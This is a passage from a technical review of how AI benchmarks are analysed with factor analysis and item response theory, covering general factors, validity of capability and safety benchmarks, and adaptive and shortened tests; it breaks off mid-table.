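The choice of tests matters at least as much. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from MMLU, and their three measures of subject knowledge correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting numbers of factors in earlier studies partly to insufficiently diverse tests.

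Benchmark averages can hide abilities as well. Suppose two benchmarks each contain equal numbers of arithmetic and history questions, and skill in one subject is unrelated to skill in the other. Apart from random error, the two averages will correlate perfectly, and factor analysis will find one factor. It would find two uncorrelated factors if the questions were grouped by subject. Grouping items into long tests also reduces random error, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests in Ilić and Gignac, with at most 53 items each, the average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for all twelve. Lower random error explains some of the difference in correlations between AI models and people, who take shorter tests and whose performance varies from day to day.

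Item-level analysis avoids the first of these problems, but it depends on local independence. There are also far too few models available to estimate how each of thousands of items relates to every other, so *AI Cartography* used repeated samples of items.

### Why one factor and several can both fit

Take four tests, two of mathematics and two of language. Let the correlation be 0.79 within each pair and 0.68 across pairs, the medians that Epoch AI found within and across categories. At least two descriptions reproduce these correlations exactly:

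- **Two related abilities.** Each test has a loading of 0.89 on either mathematics or language, and the two abilities correlate 0.86.
- **One general factor with additions.** All four tests have a loading of 0.82 on the general factor. The mathematics tests also have a loading of 0.33 on a factor of their own, and so do the language tests.

The first principal component covers 79% of the variance in these scores, so one number per model summarizes them well. The second component has an eigenvalue of only 0.43. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both reject it, even with unlimited data, although a model with two abilities fits the scores perfectly. With $m$ tests of each kind, the second eigenvalue is 0.21 + 0.11$m$, which passes 1 once there are eight tests of each. An analyst could therefore find one factor or two in the same models, depending only on the number of tests of each kind.

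A single score is a simple way to follow overall progress and loses little information, but the second dimension matters when choosing a model for mathematical work. When two abilities correlate 0.86, the gap between a model's standing on the two still has a standard deviation about 0.53 times that of either ability across models. Differences of this size can affect the choice of model, even when the general factor is strong.

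### Factors and mechanisms

None of these descriptions shows what happens inside a model. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose performance depends on 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate about 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component would explain 54% of the variance and parallel analysis would indicate a single factor, even though no skill is general.

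Krakauer draws on this history to distinguish a statistical general factor, which summarizes how scores vary together, from a causal one, a single capacity that produces good results on every test. Epoch AI makes a similar contrast between a "deep" world, where one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" one, where the abilities are separate. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, because developers in the contingent world work on all the abilities at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding with tools and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

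The two views differ on how models should score on a task that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark, free of material that models saw in training, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, on abstract patterns, spatial search and switching between rules. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, as expected if models have a general ability. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated only 0.09 with that average. Both figures are very uncertain because only ten models were tested.

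Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models have to the same degree, even if every answer depends on it. Testing whether a factor corresponds to something inside a model requires an experiment. Kearns suggests altering the internal circuits linked to a capability to see whether scores on its tests change together.

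## Whether questions measure the skills they are named after

A factor that several tests share may differ from the skill they are named after. Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures the skill in its title. Convergent evidence is strong agreement between different tests of one concept, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different concepts. If two reasoning tests rank AI models in the same order, but a history quiz also ranks them that way, there is convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. The reasoning tests may then measure something much broader than reasoning.

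Tests can also agree because they share a format. Two multiple-choice tests may both favour models that reply with a bare letter, as instructed. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that separates the concept from the format by testing every concept in every format. For example, one would test arithmetic and chemistry by multiple choice and again by written answers, then compare the correlations among the four tests. Suppose that each standardized score is a weighted sum of a general ability $G$, the concept $T$, the format $M$ and a remainder $e$, all unrelated:

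$$x=gG+cT+mM+e$$

When $G$, $T$ and $M$ are scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is $g^2$, plus $c^2$ if they share a concept, plus $m^2$ if they share a format. The correlations for $g = 0.7$ are as follows.

| What the two tests share | Concept matters more ($c=0.5$, $m=0.3$) | Format matters more ($c=0.3$, $m=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Format only | 0.58 | 0.74 |
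| Neither | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the right-hand column, each arithmetic test correlates more strongly with a chemistry test in its own format than with the other arithmetic test, even though the correlation of 0.58 between the two arithmetic tests may look high.

### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks concern capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers often describe vaguely what their benchmarks measure, so the team grouped the benchmarks under 11 broad concepts. The team ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

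The team first dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model barely outscored the median one, and the other four mostly measured whether models followed the output format. On bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route with two directions. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, the average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Correlations among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. The gap was smaller among models released before October 2024 (0.21) than among later ones (0.38), so old, weak models did not cause it.

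Capability benchmarks, by contrast, lacked discriminant evidence. Desai and colleagues found that, with summarization left out, two benchmarks of the same concept correlated no more on average than two benchmarks of different concepts. They did not remove the general factor, which raises both averages equally in the formula above. It can't hide a large effect of the concepts by itself, but a strong general factor leaves less variation for the concepts to explain. The result also depends on how benchmarks are grouped. In Epoch AI's data, described earlier, scores agreed somewhat more within categories than across them.

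Rankings use only benchmark averages, so the team also compared answers to single items on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, $A$ and $B$, it fitted two versions of the Rasch model. One gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it two:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(X_{ij}=1)=\begin{cases}\sigma(\theta_i^A-b_j)&\text{if item } j \text{ is in } A\\ \sigma(\theta_i^B-b_j)&\text{if item } j \text{ is in } B\end{cases}$$

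The team withheld 20% of the answers, predicted them with both versions and compared the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A gain in AUC near zero means one shared ability predicts the answers about as well as two separate ones.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
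| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks of the same concept | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks of the same concept | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate skills helps no more than treating two reasoning benchmarks as separate skills. Ethics questions share an ability with capability questions about as much as capability questions do with each other, so the ethics questions may largely test knowledge or reasoning.

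All the gains look small, partly because both versions estimate the difficulty of every item, which already predicts many answers regardless of the abilities involved. The published margins of error are tiny, but they come from resampling items and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

The largest gain, 0.062, is also the hardest to interpret. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests), with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues interpret this as a case of two clearly distinct concepts. But the Rasch model assumes that more ability raises the chance of success on every item, so it can't represent a single tendency, such as caution, that helps with harmful requests and hurts with harmless ones. The team reversed the scores of some other safety benchmarks for this reason, but describes no reversal here. The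 gain could therefore come from one tendency with opposite effects on the two tests.

Two benchmarks occasionally rank models similarly by average score even though the patterns of answers to individual questions are quite different. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a test of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, rank the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57. Yet modelling the two benchmarks with separate abilities improves the predictions by 0.063, about as much as it does for refusal and over-refusal.

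### The influence of format

Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, so we can compare how much scores depend on the group and on the benchmark. If these benchmarks measured gender bias, a model's gender scores on them should agree. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average across benchmarks was at most 0.28. A model that stereotypes one group may well stereotype others, which would raise the correlation within a benchmark, but this doesn't explain why gender scores from different benchmarks agree so little.

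The team also used a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. With only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. Regrading four benchmarks with a different language model left the result unchanged, so the original choice of grader doesn't explain it.

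These coefficients are weaker evidence about format than they appear. Every benchmark in the regression that a language model graded is a refusal test, and only one refusal test, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, is graded another way. The regression therefore can barely separate what a test measures from how it is graded. The apparent effect of grading could be the difference between what a model is able to do (an ability) and what it tends to do (a propensity). The multiple-choice refusal test did cluster with other multiple-choice tests, as expected if format matters, but it is a single case. A full version of Campbell and Fiske's design would also need reasoning problems that a language model grades.

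### A bias test that follows reasoning

Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis had linked BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, to reasoning. Desai and colleagues tested the link by comparing BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The correlation with reasoning was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). For contrast, they made the same comparison for OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, using three capability concepts. The differences ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so OR-Bench's current label fits far better than any of the three.

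BBQ's questions suggest why its scores track reasoning ability. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, but it may also have misread the text.

However, stronger models may also come from developers who train more thoroughly against stereotypes. BBQ scores would then correlate with reasoning ability even if BBQ measured bias well. One could test this by rewriting the puzzles without any stereotype, for example with two people of the same sex, and checking whether models still name one of them. The answer matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

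In another bias test, from the DecodingTrust suite, models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000. The score depends on the gap between the predictions for different groups. A model that knows more about real income differences may show a larger gap and receive a worse fairness score. The test's correlation with knowledge benchmarks is 0.14 stronger than its correlation with other bias benchmarks.

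### Different abilities within one benchmark

A benchmark may also contain several groups of questions that measure different things. To find such groups, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 openly downloadable models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are usually used to test general reasoning and ten to test safety. The fit estimates each model's level on several abilities, along with each question's difficulty and its discrimination on those abilities. It uses no labels for what each benchmark is supposed to measure.

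Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety, and both reappeared each time the team repeated the analysis. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. The published correlations for most safety benchmarks are negative, so the table reverses the sign of the safety dimension, which is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
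|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (attempts to get around safeguards) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ again belongs with the reasoning tests. Rotating the two axes could change these numbers, but it would not move BBQ away from MMLU-Pro and toward HarmBench. The correlations look stronger than they would on new data, because the benchmark scores and the estimated abilities come from the same answers.

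In HarmBench, results on requests to write a phishing email followed the safety dimension much more closely than results on requests for copyrighted song lyrics. In WildJailbreak, results on the 2,000 harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while results on the 250 harmless ones leaned toward general reasoning, perhaps because a model has to recognize that a suspicious-looking request is innocent. A program that refused everything would pass all the harmful prompts and fail all the harmless ones, yet still score 89% overall.

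Ai2 also used the fitted abilities to predict whether models would answer withheld questions correctly. These predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their expected results on randomly withheld questions. The abilities are therefore more useful for examining questions than for replacing the overall ranking. They also depend on which benchmarks are included. The 16 benchmarks were chosen for reasoning and safety, so an ability specific to chemistry, for example, had little chance of appearing as a main dimension. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

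### Assumptions that fail on AI data

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three core assumptions of standard IRT: a single ability, local independence, and monotonicity (more ability always raises the chance of success). When these assumptions hold, researchers can compare the abilities of test-takers even if they answered different items. This is a large part of the method's appeal for AI, where few models have taken all the same tests.

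The assumption of a single ability fails for a mixed benchmark such as WildJailbreak. The estimate then blends two traits, so adding harmless prompts could change the ranking of unchanged models. Local independence fails when items share something beyond the fitted abilities, as some pairs did in *AI Cartography*. The fit then counts the same evidence more than once, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

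WMDP violates monotonicity under both scoring methods. Ai2 counts it as a success when a model fails to give the dangerous knowledge, so abler models get lower scores. Desai and colleagues counted right answers as successes and refusals as errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score may understate its knowledge. A weak model fails because it doesn't know the answer, a stronger one succeeds, and a still stronger one may refuse. The chance of a right answer then rises with ability and later falls, and no values of an item's difficulty and discrimination can produce that curve.

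Item parameters should also stay similar when a test changes in a way that doesn't affect the skill. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined this with MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The items' discriminations correlated only 0.10 on average between languages, ranging from −0.07 (English and Japanese) to 0.28 (German and Russian). The paper concludes that discrimination depends on how a problem is worded in each language. Guessing rates, estimated with another version of IRT, agreed more between languages, with average correlations of about 0.35 on both MGSM and MMLU.

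Wording may well matter, but noisy estimates could produce the same result. If random error makes up 70% of the variation in the estimated discriminations, the estimates from two languages would correlate at most 0.3 even if the true values were identical. Estimating the parameters separately from two halves of the models in one language would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

Noise is a serious possibility because so few AI models are available. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues showed that the faster fitting tools can be unreliable with so few models, especially if abilities don't follow a bell curve. A method that assumes a bell curve pulls uncertain estimates toward the middle, but there may be hardly any models there if they form separate clusters of weak and strong systems. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in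 simulations that py-irt, a popular program that uses a fast approximation called variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives, and dropped it from the comparisons on real benchmarks. A surprising item parameter may therefore be due to the software as much as to the question.

### Tests written for people

Developers often give AI models exams written for people, but the evidence linking those exams' questions to skills comes from research on human test-takers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares this to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

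Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested whether questions work in the same way for both groups. Differential item functioning means that two test-takers of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of solving an item. For each item $j$, they fitted

$$\log\frac{P(X_{ij}=1)}{1-P(X_{ij}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1R_i+\beta_2G_i+\beta_3R_iG_i$$

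where $R_i$ is the test-taker's score on all the other items, and $G_i$ is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the item favours one group over equally able members of the other. They used a chemistry test that 931 school pupils had taken and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, and had six chatbots take each test 20 times. This procedure flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 exam items. These are four of the flagged chemistry items:

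| Item | Pupils who answered correctly | Chatbot runs with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Pupils and chatbots had similar overall success rates, at about 71% and 76%. But across all 22 items, their success rates had a correlation of about −0.07, so an item's difficulty for pupils did not predict its difficulty for chatbots.

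The 120 chatbot runs come from only six systems, and repeated runs of one system share its quirks, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. It is also unclear why the items differ between groups. The chatbots received each test as a file with figures and formulas, and may have missed some items because they misread a figure, not because they lacked the chemistry knowledge. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, points out that the method can flag a difference between groups but can't establish its cause. Different item difficulties also don't prove that a test has different factors in the two groups.

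Personality questionnaires allow a more direct comparison of structure. Some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite, so people who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second. For neuroticism, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.82 between the two sets of answers among 20,993 people, and of +0.68 among 56 language models. Models that agreed with statements of the trait also tended to agree with statements of its opposite, so the differences between models mostly reflected a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content, rather than neuroticism. This result shows that the relationship between a test's items can reverse when AI models take it, but it doesn't show that exams fail in the same way, because a questionnaire has no right answers.

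### Concepts with several valid parts

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. They compare the concepts these benchmarks measure to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs make up the concept by definition, so the total can be useful even if they don't correlate. In a factor model, one underlying ability produces all the scores, so they have to correlate.

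Tests of refusal may plausibly disagree because refusal has separate parts. A model may refuse to help with weapons but reproduce song lyrics, and tests of the two should then disagree. If refusal does have separate parts, a benchmark that covers one of them doesn't measure refusal as a whole, and a statistical model shouldn't treat refusal as a single ability. Any total score also needs a justification for how it weights the parts. The explanation can be tested by comparing two tests of the same part, such as refusing to write phishing emails, which should agree even if they use different formats.

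The idea that a concept has separate parts explains the other findings less well. Even if race and gender are separate parts of bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree with one another, and they hardly do. The idea also can't explain why reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree as much across the two concepts as within each one.

Weak agreement can also come from noise. If random error makes up half the variation in each of two sets of scores, they will correlate at most 0.5 even when both tests measure the same thing. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the bias results, because scores for different groups on the same benchmark agree much better. For refusal, researchers could split each benchmark in half at random and compare the rankings from the two halves. If the halves agree well but different benchmarks don't, the benchmarks measure different things, which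 could be valid parts of refusal or side effects of how each test was built.

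## Predicting answers to withheld questions

Researchers measure predictive validity by hiding part of the response matrix and predicting it from the rest. The difficulty depends on which part they hide.

### Three kinds of hidden data

If only A's answer to item 4 is missing from the invented matrix of Models A, B and C, A's other answers still indicate how able A is, and B's and C's answers to item 4 indicate how hard it is. If the whole column for item 4 is missing, nothing in the matrix shows its difficulty, and a prediction has to rely on the item's text or on a skill map. If a new Model D has answered only item 1, the matrix shows how hard the other items are but almost nothing about D.

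*Agent psychometrics* (2026), which covers AI agents that write code, tests each case separately and sets a simple forecast to beat.

| Hidden | Still available | Forecast to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Other answers by the same model and to the same item | Ordinary IRT |
| Whole items | The items' text; each model's answers to other items | Each model's average success rate |
| A new model's answers, all or most | Other models' answers to every item | Each item's average success rate |

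The items in the second row still come from familiar benchmarks. Hiding a whole benchmark is harder, and the next section covers it.

### AUC and question difficulty

Most of these tests report AUC. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the method gave the right answer the higher probability of success, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a method gives four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first and third are right. That makes four pairs, and the right answer has the higher probability in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 0.75.

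Only the order matters. Halving all four probabilities leaves the AUC at 0.75, although the predicted average score falls from 60% to 30%.

A method can get a good AUC without distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Suppose 80% of models solve each easy question, 20% solve each hard one, and there are equally many of both. A forecast based only on the question gives every model 0.8 on the easy ones and 0.2 on the hard ones. AUC compares every right answer with every wrong answer. In 64% of these pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one, so the forecast orders them correctly. Another 32% are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

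*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula, for repeated attempts at the same problems:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. On those pairs, a forecast based only on the question scores exactly 0.5. The same split applies to a response matrix. With 1,905 test questions, at most about one pair in 1,900 has both answers to the same question, so the pooled AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions.

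A forecast can also score well by using only differences in systems' overall ability. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a forecast that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715, because more capable systems succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this method can't rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. One remedy is to compute AUC within groups. *LPDS* (2026) computes it among variations of the same question template, then averages the results, weighting each template by its number of pairs.

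### SkillEval on seen and unseen questions

Arda and colleagues tested SkillEval, which estimates 100 named skills, on all three kinds of hidden data. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100 for the first two. IRTNet is the unrestricted model mentioned earlier.

| Method | Single answers hidden | Whole questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT, one ability | 86.2 | Cannot predict |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 81.7 | 72.2 |
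| IRTNet, 232 to 1,024 unnamed dimensions | 81.4 to 81.7 | 75.0 to 75.4 |

The one-ability model did clearly better when its training data included every question. But the methods also treat questions differently, so this doesn't show that AI models have only one ability. The IRT model estimates a separate difficulty and discrimination for each question from thousands of answers, while SkillEval calculates both from the question's wording. A fair comparison of one ability with 100 would give both methods the same freedom to fit the questions. The result does suggest that knowing each question's difficulty improves AUC more than having a detailed profile of the AI model being tested.

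*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 41,871 questions but only 12 models. Its one-ability model, fitted with a neural network, predicted withheld answers with an AUC of 0.85. Replacing each question's identifier in the network's input with a numerical summary of the question's wording lowered the AUC to 0.83.

To test predictions on wholly withheld questions, Arda and colleagues trained on 7,618 questions and predicted answers to the other 1,905. Ordinary IRT can't make these predictions because it has no difficulty estimate for a new question. IRTNet beat SkillEval by about three points, probably because it can use all its dimensions for every question, while SkillEval can use only the skills on the map. SkillEval's 72.2 may also be slightly inflated, because the team built the skill map from the text of all 9,523 questions and chose its clustering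 method partly by AUC on the test questions. They did not, however, use the answers to those questions to fit the model.

SkillEval did better at predicting benchmark scores. For each model, the team averaged the predicted probabilities over a benchmark's withheld questions and compared the result with the model's actual accuracy on them. Across models, the correlation was 0.977 for MATH and 0.966 for IFEval, compared with 0.852 and 0.718 for IRTNet. But a model's average accuracy on the same benchmark's training questions might predict the score just as well, and a user would want to see that comparison.

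Choosing a model for each question is a more demanding use, because the question's difficulty doesn't help to choose between models. For each of the 1,905 questions, SkillEval picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success, and the chosen models answered 65.7% correctly. Using the model with the highest training accuracy for every question gave 61.6%, and using the one with the highest IRT ability gave 61.1%.

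Much of this gain doesn't depend on identifying detailed skills. On MATH, for example, the first of those two fixed models solved 37.5% of the questions and the second solved 53.0%, close to SkillEval's 54.2%. Using the better of the two on each benchmark would give about 64.1% overall. That choice relies on hindsight, but the result suggests that more than half of the gain comes from knowing which benchmark a question belongs to.

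### New models with few answers

To test SkillEval on new models, Arda and colleagues trained it on 3,048 models and froze everything it had learned about questions. They then estimated profiles for 200 other models from varying numbers of answers. A model with no answers received the average profile of the training models. The table shows how well the profiles predicted answers and benchmark scores on separate test questions. Errors are in percentage points.

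| Randomly chosen answers | AUC | Error in benchmark scores | Error of a plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.682 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.682 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 0.686 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 | 0.690 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 7,618 | 0.693 | 4.2 | – |

The error fell by more than half while AUC barely changed, because the team computed AUC separately for each model. Computed this way, AUC measures only how well the predictions rank the questions for a given model. Learning that a model is strong raises its predicted chance of success on every question but need not change the order of the questions. In the Rasch model, raising ability by one unit turns predictions of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% into 92%, 80%, 64% and 40%. The predicted score rises from 50% to 69%, but the questions stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

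A method can improve this kind of AUC only by learning which questions are unusually easy or hard for the particular model. Skill profiles are meant to capture this, but 7,618 answers improved the AUC by only 0.011. In this test, the profiles mostly captured how good a model was overall and on each benchmark, though better difficulty estimates or a better map might show more.

The plain count in the last column is the share of right answers on each benchmark. With 100 answers spread over five benchmarks, it did worse than assuming that every new model is average. With 500, it did nearly as well as SkillEval. SkillEval's advantage with few answers comes at least partly from starting at the average profile and moving away from it only as evidence accumulates. A plain count adjusted in the same way would be a fairer comparison. Some of the remaining error is also due to chance, which can move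 a score on IFEval by several points because it has only 100 test questions.

### What the named skills add

A profile should predict more than a model's general strength. On withheld questions, SkillEval's estimated skill levels correlated 0.73 on average with a model's accuracy on each skill. But the questions for some skills are easier for every model, which could produce much of this correlation.

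Arda and colleagues therefore also compared models on one skill at a time, using the 41 skills with at least ten withheld questions. For each skill, they calculated the partial correlation between the models' estimated levels and their accuracy on its withheld questions, controlling for each model's performance on the training questions. For comparison, they shuffled the withheld questions among the skills within each benchmark and repeated the calculation.

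| Held constant | Actual skill labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

In the first row, the correlation is 0.35 with the actual labels and 0.22 when the questions under each label are replaced with random ones from the same benchmarks. Most of the 0.35 therefore reflects which benchmarks a model is good at. The second row removes this influence, and the actual labels still do better than shuffled ones, so the skills carry some information about differences within a benchmark.

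Almost none of that information is left in the third row. Subtasks are the benchmark makers' own divisions, such as BBH's puzzles about who is lying. Some overlap between skills and subtasks was to be expected, because the skill-labelling prompt named the benchmark and subtask. Accuracy on as few as ten questions is also noisy, which weakens any correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to prefer 100 generated skills to 38 subtask averages for predictions within these benchmarks.

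AUC was also almost the same with 50 skills as with 500, which suggests that fine distinctions between skills matter little for predicting answers. Using more skills did help somewhat in choosing a model for each question, where the success rate rose from 64.0% with 50 skills to 67.6% with 500.

### Adaptive tests and short benchmarks

Ability estimates are already useful for making tests cheaper. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each question using the answers so far. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual loop: choose the question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, update the estimate, and stop when its standard error is small enough. For two-parameter IRT, the information $I_j$ from question $j$ and the standard error after a set of questions are

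$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j),\qquad \text{SE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

where $a_j$ is the discrimination and $p_j$ the predicted chance of success. With a discrimination of 2, a question that the model has a 50% chance of solving gives 1 unit of information, and one that it has a 95% chance of solving gives 0.19. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 questions of the first kind or about 526 of the second.

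Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built an adaptive test called ATLAS from the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid repeatedly using the same ones, and gives each model at least 30. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it used an average of 41 questions from a pool of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole pool by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random questions.

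This is a large saving over the full benchmark, but the saving over random questions is smaller. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentages of right answers, ATLAS's estimates differed from the full HellaSwag score by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. ATLAS thus needed roughly half as many questions as random sampling for similar accuracy. Its stated precision also seems optimistic. The tests stopped at a target standard error of 0.1, which implies an average error in ability of about 0.08, half the ability error ATLAS had on HellaSwag.

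In SkillEval's tests of new models, 20 adaptively chosen answers estimated benchmark scores with the same 6.1-point error as 100 random ones. But the skill profiles estimated from those 20 answers correlated only 0.42 with profiles estimated from all 7,618. With 500 adaptively chosen answers, the correlation was still only 0.66. A reliable skill profile can therefore require many more answers than a good estimate of a benchmark score.

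Short benchmarks with a fixed set of questions are simpler to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU accurately. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to 858. It removed questions that hardly distinguished between models, fitted IRT to a selection of the rest, and kept the most informative question at each of many levels of ability. It used the answers to those 858 questions to reconstruct individual benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 points and the overall average with an error of 0.58. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 for the overall average, so careful selection helped, but a random selection could also do well.

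Developers who test many versions of a model can save a lot of computation this way. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on such methods and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. Separating two models with similar scores may take almost the full test. Adaptive tests also give different questions to different models, which makes direct comparison harder.

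### Known scores and unknown ones

Reconstructing a benchmark score is much easier than predicting how a model will do on something new. The short test consists of questions from the full one, and earlier models have already answered all of them. Errors on single questions also partly cancel in the average. Even without any theory of skills, 100 random questions will usually estimate a percentage score to within 10 points, and this holds even if the benchmark measures no particular skill. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the questions overlap statistically, but it isn't evidence that the inferred abilities extend to other tasks.

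Training models on a short test can also make it a less accurate predictor of their scores on the full one. Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of their short benchmark. The models' scores on it rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points, but by at most 3.3 on a second version with different questions. Full scores reconstructed from the first version would have overestimated the improvement.

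Even reconstruction becomes difficult when new models are stronger than the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 answers from each new model. In one experiment, the old and new models were random samples from the same group, while in the other, the old models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points for four of the methods.

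| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
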